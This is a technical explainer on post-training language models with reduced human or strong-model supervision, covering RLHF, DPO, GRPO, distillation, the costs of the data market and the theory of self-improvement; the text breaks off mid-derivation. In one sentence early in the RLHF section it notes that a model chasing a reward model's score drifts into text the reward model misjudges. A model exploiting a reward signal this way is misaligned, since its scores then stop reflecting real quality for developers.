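# Post-training with less human and strong-model supervision: costs, risks and evidence on quality

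## What supervision post-training uses and where it comes from

Post-training is the second stage in building a large language model. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts a neural network's numerical weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Nobody has to grade these predictions, because the text already contains the right answers. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. This requires tasks for the model to practise on, examples of good answers, and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. These have come mostly from people and, increasingly, from stronger models. Human work is expensive and a stronger model may not exist, so developers want to know how much of this supervision a model can supply for itself before its quality suffers.

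The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what post-training changes by comparing two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, responds with only Bush's name and his dates in office.

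Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the idea that post-training mostly draws out what pre-training put in. He expects this to hold only for light post-training recipes, since developers now spend far more computation on post-training. The supervision a model needs depends on whether it already produces the right behaviour. If it sometimes does, a signal that picks out that behaviour is enough; if it never does, the behaviour has to come from another source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, between "reshaping", which moves probability among behaviours the model already shows, and "support expansion", which brings practically absent behaviours within reach. They class most reinforcement learning as reshaping and say that demonstrations can do either.

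### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts.

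Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, so the contractors also ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

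where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The language model then wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, which carried no human labels at all, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted its weights towards high-scoring answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

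A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it trained on, and a language model in pursuit of a high score soon writes text of another kind. RLHF therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point. The KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

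Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

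$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the difference of two rewards. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the model in training gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. Putting the difference of rewards into the reward model's loss then leaves

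$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big),$$

which the developer can minimise directly on the language model. DPO generates no fresh answers during training. It still needs the preference pairs.

Where a program can check an answer, training can do without preference data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program compares a final number with a known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of answers to each question, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

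$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, while some later set-ups such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave it out. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites a large gain for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards without any supervised fine-tuning first and went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

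GRPO accepts any number as $r_i$. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) ran GRPO on about 117,000 user instructions with scores from separate judge models. Judges that scored one answer at a time used a scale of 0 to 9. The model in training can also supply $r_i$ itself, and many attempts to remove supervision use this approach.

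Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. In its simple form the teacher writes the answers for supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's roughly one million fine-tuning examples were mostly synthetic, according to Lambert, and came from a mix of models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher rates every token of it with the signal

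$$\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}},$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities that teacher and student give the token after the text so far. The signal is positive when the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. Recent recipes use several teachers at once: nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. In recipes of this kind developers first give the specialists their own fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, so the outside supervision went in a stage earlier. A model can even act as its own teacher if one copy sees a hint that the other lacks, which is self-distillation.

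### Four parts of supervision and four sources

"Less supervision" is ambiguous until one says which piece has gone. Supervision has four parts:

- the tasks, meaning the prompts or problems;
- the answers, meaning the texts that training makes more or less probable;
- the judgments, meaning the scores, rankings or verdicts on particular answers;
- the standard, meaning whatever the judgments go by, such as labelling instructions, a rubric, an answer key or the rules of a proof checker.

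Each part can come from people, a stronger model, a program or document, or the model being trained. Outside supervision is any training signal that the model being trained did not produce.

Human judgments should be distinguished from the standards they apply. In InstructGPT, contractors made the judgments, but the researchers wrote the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even with the same instructions, the training labelers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

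A reward computed by a program may still rely on a human standard, such as a reference answer written by an expert, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Their survey sorts methods into five levels, from a human judgment for each training item to a loop in which tasks, rewards and model all develop together. It treats the source of the rewards separately from the source of the tasks. The table below also splits rewards into the judgments and the standard behind them. It counts a reference answer as part of the standard if the model never imitates it.

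The methods in the last four rows remove more supervision. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using written principles. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own outputs. Majority-vote methods reward answers that match the most common answer among the model's own samples. In self-play, the model also writes the problems, and in the version shown, a code interpreter checks the solutions.

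| Method | Tasks | Answers | Judgments | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | People | People | None on single answers | People (writing instructions) |
| RLHF with a reward model | People | The model itself | People, then a reward model fitted to their rankings | People (labelling instructions) |
| DPO | People | The model itself | People | People (labelling instructions) |
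| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | People | The model itself | Program | People or documents (answer keys, tests) |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | People | Stronger model | None on single answers | Stronger model |
| On-policy distillation | People | The model itself | Stronger model, token by token | Stronger model |
| Constitutional AI (preference stage) | People | A model | A model | People (written principles) |
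| Self-rewarding | People or the model itself | The model itself | The model itself | People (a written judging prompt) |
| Majority-vote reward | People | The model itself | The model itself | The model itself (its most frequent answer) |
| Self-play with a code interpreter | The model itself | The model itself | Program | Program (the rules of the language) |

The table shows typical cases, and variants differ. For example, developers often run DPO on preferences supplied by a model. Every row still relies on something from outside the model. Constitutional AI uses human principles in place of human rankings, and self-play needs no human problems but still depends on the interpreter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that "Self-play does not eliminate curation". It moves the curation to whatever decides that a generated solution counts. The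 majority-vote row comes closest to a closed loop, in which the model gets only unlabelled prompts, or none, and produces every answer, reward and judgment itself. The table also leaves out earlier training. All these methods start from a model that learned from human text, and many start from one that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

The source of a judgment affects both its price and its errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a strong bias. Disagreements among labelers tend to average out over thousands of comparisons. A model's bias toward some kind of answer does not average out, and every training step pushes the trained model further toward such answers. When a model judges its own answers, the bias in its judgments and the faults in its answers may have the same cause,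 in which case nothing in the loop can reveal the mistake.

### What "without degrading quality" means

Claims that a method needs less supervision and loses no quality can rest on quite different comparisons. Four tests separate them:

1. The model is better than the one training started from.
2. It is as good as its supervised counterpart, the same model after the same method with true labels or a stronger teacher.
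3. It is still good after prolonged training.
4. It has not lost abilities that the training left alone.

Beating the starting model is the weakest of these tests. A base model may fail a benchmark partly because its answers aren't in the format the grading script expects, and almost any training on the right format will fix that. Comparison with the supervised counterpart is a harder test because supervised training fixes the format too. Prolonged training matters because the best score in a run can hide a later decline. Using labelled questions to choose the best checkpoint also reintroduces some outside supervision.

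Post-training can weaken abilities it does not target, even when humans provide all the supervision. Ouyang and colleagues found that, after RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

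The size of such losses depends partly on who wrote the training answers. Lambert describes an experiment on navigating city streets in which the test switched from absolute directions (north, east) to relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. He also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that forgetting closely follows the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point ($R^2=0.96$). In their comparison, the whole advantage of reinforcement learning came from training on the model's own outputs rather than on fixed outside data. These results favour methods in which the model writes its own answers. They don't establish what happens when the model also supplies the rewards, since wrong rewards can also move a model far from its starting point.

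For the comparison with the supervised counterpart, one ratio is useful. The share of the supervised gain recovered is

$$\frac{\text{self-supervised score}-\text{starting score}}{\text{supervised score}-\text{starting score}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40% on a mathematics test before training, 56% after training with true labels, and 52% after training with rewards it gives itself. Self-reward achieves 12 of the 16 points gained with true labels, a share of 75%. A share of 100% would mean the model did as well without the labels as with them, and a negative share would mean it got worse than before training.

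The ratio becomes unreliable when the supervised gain is small, because measurement error then makes up much of the denominator. In the example, an error of one point in the self-supervised score moves the share only to 69% or 81%. If the supervised run instead reached only 42% and the self-supervised run 41%, the share would be 50%, and the same error would move it to 0% or 100%. An error of one point is small for a test of 500 questions, where a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error in the difference between them, but we could still learn very little from a two-point gain.

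A low starting score distorts the ratio in the other direction. Lambert notes that prompt formatting alone can take a model from 60% to near zero. If the model in the first example had started at 20% only because of its answer format, the share would be 32/36, or 89%, even though neither trained model had changed. A careless supervised run also inflates the share, which would have been 100% if that run had stopped at 52%. The ratio means little without the three scores used to compute it.

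## Spending and supply: what outside supervision costs and where it runs short

A method that recovers 75% of the supervised gain may still be the better choice if the supervision it replaces would have been very expensive, or if nobody could have supplied it. The market for training data gives some evidence about the price and availability of supervision.

### What developers pay for expert work

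Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 as a recruiting service, hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write tasks, reference answers and grading criteria for AI developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

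These are gross figures, and most of the money goes to contractors. Their share is about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi relayed a report by The Information. Other figures are consistent with that share. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, quotes the chief executive as saying that annualised revenue (one month's revenue scaled up to a year) passed $2 billion in June. Two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

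In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025 (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Part of the sum bought shares from employees, so Mercor received less than $750 million in new capital. It has not disclosed how much went to employees.

Pay varies widely with the work. Zhou Yixiao's feature *揭秘Mercor* (2026) describes an advertisement offering experts in Chinese law $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. Contractors on a project about short videos told Forbes that they had earned $21 an hour and were then offered $16 on another project; Mercor disputed the report. The tasks have also become elaborate. For one debugging exercise, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs,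 hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and sets up the accompanying chat records, monitoring tools and reference repair.

Developers increasingly buy such exercises as complete reinforcement learning tasks, each with a prompt and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, $20,000. The software in which the model acts costs extra. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, puts the price of a simulated website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

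### Human data compared with computation

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on data was about 3.1 times spending on computing in 2024. They added up revenue estimates for data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and compared the total with the publicly reported training costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

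The two sums cover different things. The computing sum counts only final training runs, so it omits data centres, research experiments and failed runs. The data sum includes all of vendors' revenue, including any from evaluation work, unreleased models and customers who don't build language models. It also omits the developers' own data teams, which makes human data look cheaper than it is.

Human data can cost more than a model's final training run and still be a modest part of the cost of developing the model, which also includes research computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. If 91% of Mercor's June revenue came from foundation-model makers, they were together paying Mercor about $1.8 billion a year, less than a tenth of OpenAI's projected figure. Mercor has several large competitors, so total spending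 on human data is higher, but Barber and Denain still expect computing costs to far exceed what developers spend on training environments.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in data costs to Mercor, but Mercor was too small to raise the market total that much. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million at the end of 2024, a year in which Scale AI took in about $870 million. The 88-fold figure is probably an average of individual vendors' growth rates, which would let one small, fast-growing vendor account for most of it.

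Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per training example. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computation in its reinforcement learning. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computation. This estimate assumes that people wrote the examples for the purpose, and Zhu and Kang had no actual labelling bill to work from. Data and computation would cost the same at about $3.60 per example, a plausible price for a problem collected with its answer from an existing source. The second case study is SkyRL-SQL, a database-query model trained with 600 examples and $360 of computation. At $100 each, its examples would cost $60,000, 167 times as much as the computation, partly because the model had so little training.

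### The price of a judgment

A single human judgment costs little, but the total is high when training needs hundreds of thousands of them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI built by having people label the individual steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They supplied 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. OpenAI kept about 800,000 of these for training and dropped the other quarter, which had served as quality control or which a labeler had been unable to complete. If each label took a minute, the full set took about 18,000 hours, which would cost $380,000 at $21 an hour or $1.4 million at $75, before any vendor's margin.

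In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues compared human and model prices for a simpler job, choosing the better of two summaries. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model's preferences in place of people's.) They estimated that a label would cost about $0.67 from a person and just under $0.06 from GPT-4. The model price assumes 830 tokens read and 61 written for an average comparison, at GPT-4's prices of the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. It covers two runs per comparison, with the summaries in swapped order, because models tend to favour one position. The human price is based on a length of 304 words and Google Cloud's rate for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out annotator training, experts' higher pay and the work of setting up the model.

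The gap has since widened. In July 2026, Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written, according to *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). At those rates, the 2023 labelling job would cost about $0.0006 per label, a hundredth of the figure at GPT-4's prices. Human labels have not become cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a model's label at under one cent.

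Developers can spend part of the saving on repeated judging. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict. Each finished example cost $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summarisation, almost all of it for judging. They assumed a human example cost $1.30, based on the costs of a 2022 project. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for general helpfulness.

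They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal budgets of each kind and had another model compare the results with reference answers. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. Human data caught up only when they raised its budget to $13,000, and then only on helpfulness and for two of the three models. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples and recovered only after about 6,000. Sources of human data also differed greatly, and preferences inferred from Reddit scores left all three models worse than no training.

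The summarisation result is less certain than the helpfulness result, because when two of the researchers judged 50 pairs of summaries themselves, they agreed on only 60%, not far above chance. The study also replaces one outside source of supervision with another. The model that wrote the synthetic answers had already had supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was about four times the size of the models in training. The study shows that a stronger model's labels are good value for developers of small models, but this doesn't help a developer who has no stronger model.

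### What a model's own supervision costs

A model that supplies its own rewards still has to generate the answers. Take a training run over 17,000 mathematics problems with 8 attempts at each and an average of 7,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the problems produces

$$17{,}000 \times 8 \times 7{,}000 = 952{,}000{,}000$$

tokens, or about 0.95 billion. The cost depends on the model:

| Model and date of price | Price per million tokens written | One pass |
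|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2026 | $0.08 | $76 |
| Qwen-3-32B, July 2026 | $0.59 | $562 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | $15.00 | $14,280 |

These are retail prices for generation and don't include updating the model's weights. Most runs also need more than one pass.

A training run has to generate the same answers with or without true labels, so removing the labels saves only their price. A developer can buy an answer key once and reuse it in every pass, but open-ended answers need new judgments each time because the model writes new answers. At $1 apiece, human verdicts on all 136,000 attempts would cost $136,000 per pass, which is why RLHF trains a reward model on a limited sample of human judgments. If Qwen-3-32B judges its own answers instead, reading each one once adds about $276 to the pass, and reading each one 32 times would add $8,800 without a discount for repeated text. A majority-vote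 reward avoids this expense because a program only has to compare final answers.

For the largest models, the computation used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at Grok 4's price, which comes to $480 per task per run, or $2,400 if each task is used five times. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should spend sums of a similar order on the tasks, because a poor task wastes the computation spent on it. Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells such tasks, so it gains if developers agree. That interest doesn't invalidate the argument, which also counts against tasks that models write for themselves, since even a free task wastes money if the model learns little from $2,400 of practice on it.

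### Four arguments that supply is running out

Experts don't seem to be in short supply overall, though many people argue that they are. If they were, the price of outside supervision would matter less than its availability. Mercor advertises a network of more than five million people, but this counts everyone who has signed up, and Zhou reports just over 30,000 active in a typical week. Still, the people Barber and Denain interviewed did not describe a shortage. One founder told them that "Finding the experts isn't that hard", and that the difficulty was managing them and controlling quality. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the work, which leaves the developer paying human prices for a model's output. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, whereas a general shortage would tend to push experts'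 pay up and the margin down. The average margin could hide scarcity in narrow fields, such as the one covered by the Chinese law project with its long list of requirements.

A second argument is that people cannot reliably grade work beyond their own ability. Figures on labelers show that grading is hard, but not that it has reached this limit. OpenAI admitted people to the PRM800K project if they matched its reference labels 75% of the time, and InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another. Those labelers were judging models far weaker than today's, so their disagreements reflect taste, ambiguity and carelessness at least as much as limits of ability. It would be better evidence if graders became less accurate on problems with known answers as models overtook them.

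Developers do run into the limit of human ability when they set tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees want problems that the model solves occasionally. If it never succeeds, the problem may be impossible, and one way to check is to have another expert solve it without seeing the answer. Fewer people can do that as models improve. Where a program can check the result, the grader's ability matters much less, although someone still has to write a sound check. Where neither people nor programs can judge an answer, a model's own assessment is no easier to trust, so a limit on human ability would give developers a reason to try self-supervision but wouldn't make it more likely to work.

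The third argument, that the strongest model has no stronger teacher, is true by definition but applies to few developers. Everyone behind the leader in a given skill can learn from the leader, or from an open-weight model at the prices above. The leader can still distil from its own specialist models or use self-distillation, but it loses the cheap, competent judge that Banerjee and colleagues relied on. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* shows how much a judge's strength can matter. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases. The smallest version did so in 56%, so position alone determined most of its choices.

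The fourth concern is access. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and they can close the accounts of those who do. This restricts distillation from closed models but leaves open-weight teachers available. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately chose open-weight teachers, partly because a provider can change a closed model in the middle of a study. A developer limited to open teachers loses the difference in quality between the best closed teacher and the best open one, which may be large in some skills and negligible in others.

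The supply of human supervision can also fail. Zhidongxi reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Two founders told Barber and Denain that suppliers charge four to five times the ordinary price to sell a task to only one customer. Developers who cannot use American models as teachers may find it easier to buy data from American vendors. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as clients. Such restrictions mostly move developers from one outside source to another, at a higher price or lower quality.

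### What growing purchases cannot show

Mercor could have grown just as much even if developers were able to train models without human supervision, as long as the resulting loss in quality would cost them more than the data does. Its growth therefore doesn't prove that models need human supervision.

Buying tasks does not show that a developer thinks model-written ones are much worse. Suppose a task uses $2,400 of computation over its lifetime, as Erdil and colleagues estimate, whether the developer buys it or has the model write it for free. Suppose also that the model-written task yields some fraction of the bought one's benefit, and that benefits add up across tasks. At a price of $2,000, the bought task costs $4,400 in total, so the free one is better value only if it yields more than 2,400/4,400, or 55%, of the benefit. At a price of $200, the threshold rises to 92%. A developer who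 keeps buying $200 tasks may therefore still believe that model-written ones yield 90% of the benefit.

Vendors' revenue also combines spending on training and testing, because a task with a grader can be used for either. A developer that trained entirely on its own judgments would still want outside tests to check whether the training had worked. One supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, but that is a single firm's experience.

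Mercor's revenue forecast is a sales pitch to investors, and it is no more help than past sales in judging whether foundation-model companies will need less human help. It has these companies providing less than a third of Mercor's revenue by 2030, but their purchases could still grow enormously. Zhou gives the forecast for total revenue in that year as nearly $69 billion. A third of that would be $23 billion, about 40 times what foundation-model companies paid Mercor in the first half of 2026.

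A fall in purchases would be just as hard to interpret. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing "substantially more in-housing", which moves human work from vendors to the developers' own staff without reducing it.

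## Theory: when a model can improve from its own judgments

A free training signal is useful only if a model can learn from it. There is a simple argument that a model can't learn from its own output, because that output contains nothing the model did not already have.

### Information and computation

The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $X$ be some facts about the world, $Y$ the weights of a model, and $Z$ the weights of a second model that learns only from the first one's output. Then $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, and

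$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, build a strong modern form of the objection on this. A successor that perfectly reproduced its predecessor's outputs would be no better than the predecessor. If filtering or chance moves the successor somewhere else, the move counts as an improvement only by some criterion of what is better. When one model supplies the answers, the targets and the judgments, a rising score may mean only that the model agrees with itself more.

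The inequality also covers any filter that the model applies to its own answers, since the filter comes from $Y$ too. But mutual information does not measure how much computation is needed to use the information. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of 4,817 and 9,362, yet a model that has learned those rules may be unable to give the product immediately. It can write out the long multiplication, train on the result, and afterwards answer directly. No amount of computation would give it last night's football scores, because they do not follow from anything it has learned. Zenil and colleagues accept this distinction, noting that with limited resources some procedures extract information that others cannot.

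In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call such information "hidden knowledge" and treat self-improvement as a way of making it easier to use. The objection therefore limits what a model can learn from a closed loop but doesn't rule out improvement.

### The generation-verification gap

To bring out its better answers, a model has to recognise them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this requirement into a measurable quantity. In their scheme a model $f$ writes several answers to each prompt, a judge $g$ scores them, and training moves $f$ towards the answers with high scores. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the model's answers, such as the share that are correct, and let $f[w_g]$ be the distribution of answers after the judge's scores have reweighted it, for example by discarding everything below a threshold. The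 generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w_g]\big)-J(f).$$

In self-improvement the judge is the model itself, so $g=f$.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, 32% are right and accepted and 18% are wrong and accepted, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the difference between 64% and the original 40%, or 24 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however confident its judgments were. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement on each prompt. In this example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4.

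A positive gap leads to improvement only if the update transfers the quality of the filtered answers to the model. If the update loses at most $\varepsilon$ of that quality, the model gains at least $\mathrm{gap}-\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one check of each answer. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method of checking. With some methods, such as asking for written reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training. The gap was wider when the judge was stronger but narrower when the writer was, since a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check also widened the gap slightly. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, it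 rose from 2.5 points with the best single check to 3.7 with three.

Sudoku shows that a check can be easy in principle and still be too hard for some models. Large sudokus are computationally much harder to solve than to check. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering its own answers raised that by 17 percentage points. The versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from filtering.

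The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of training on a model's own judgments. Song and colleagues tested this on grade-school word problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of at least one right answer among many attempts fell. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came only from learning the answer format.

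The gap is defined for a particular judge, but self-training changes the judge at every update because the same weights write and judge the answers. A gap measured at the start is therefore weak evidence about later rounds. Computing $J$ also requires correct answers, which Song and colleagues used to choose their filtering thresholds too. A developer without them cannot measure the gap or even tell whether it is positive.

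### Whether checking facts is easier than stating them

On factual questions, there seems to be no gap between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge answers, since a model that was never trained on a fact should be unable to state or recognise it. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a trivia dataset. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering answers using the model's own judgments added less than one percentage point for it and for every smaller version.

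Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that the gap between a model's ability to check a fact and its ability to state it depends on how often the model has trained on that fact. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked each model to state the fact, to confirm it, and to reject a false version. Every model learned to check the facts before it could state them. In most models, further training then closed the gap. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to check them.

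Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024 as examples of facts with much, moderate and little coverage on the web. The models could neither state nor check the most obscure facts, could check but not reliably state those with more coverage, and could do both for the best-known ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to

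$$\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.12}\approx 87\%.$$

That would be a gap of 37 points, compared with less than one in the trivia experiment. In this test, the researchers supplied the false scores. In self-training, the model produces the false answers itself because it finds them likely, so it should be worse at rejecting them. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on answers it had checked itself, so we don't know how much of the 37-point gap would remain in self-training.

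Facts also change. When the researchers retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model could not filter outdated answers from its own training data.

### Sharpening towards likely answers

Huang and colleagues studied the simplest judgment a model can make of an answer, which is how probable it finds the whole text:

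$$r(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before self-training. Training on this reward is a form of sharpening, which means moving probability onto answers the model already scores highly, right or wrong.

A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer may be hard. Suppose an answer starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely answers start with A, while one answer has a 90% chance of following once B is chosen. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to an answer with probability 0.2 and misses the one with probability 0.36. Drawing several samples and comparing their probabilities would usually find the more probable answer. Training the model on that answer then makes the search unnecessary in future.

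In the theory, a model counts as sharpened if it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on the likeliest answer, $y^\star(x)$, for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The cost of getting there depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

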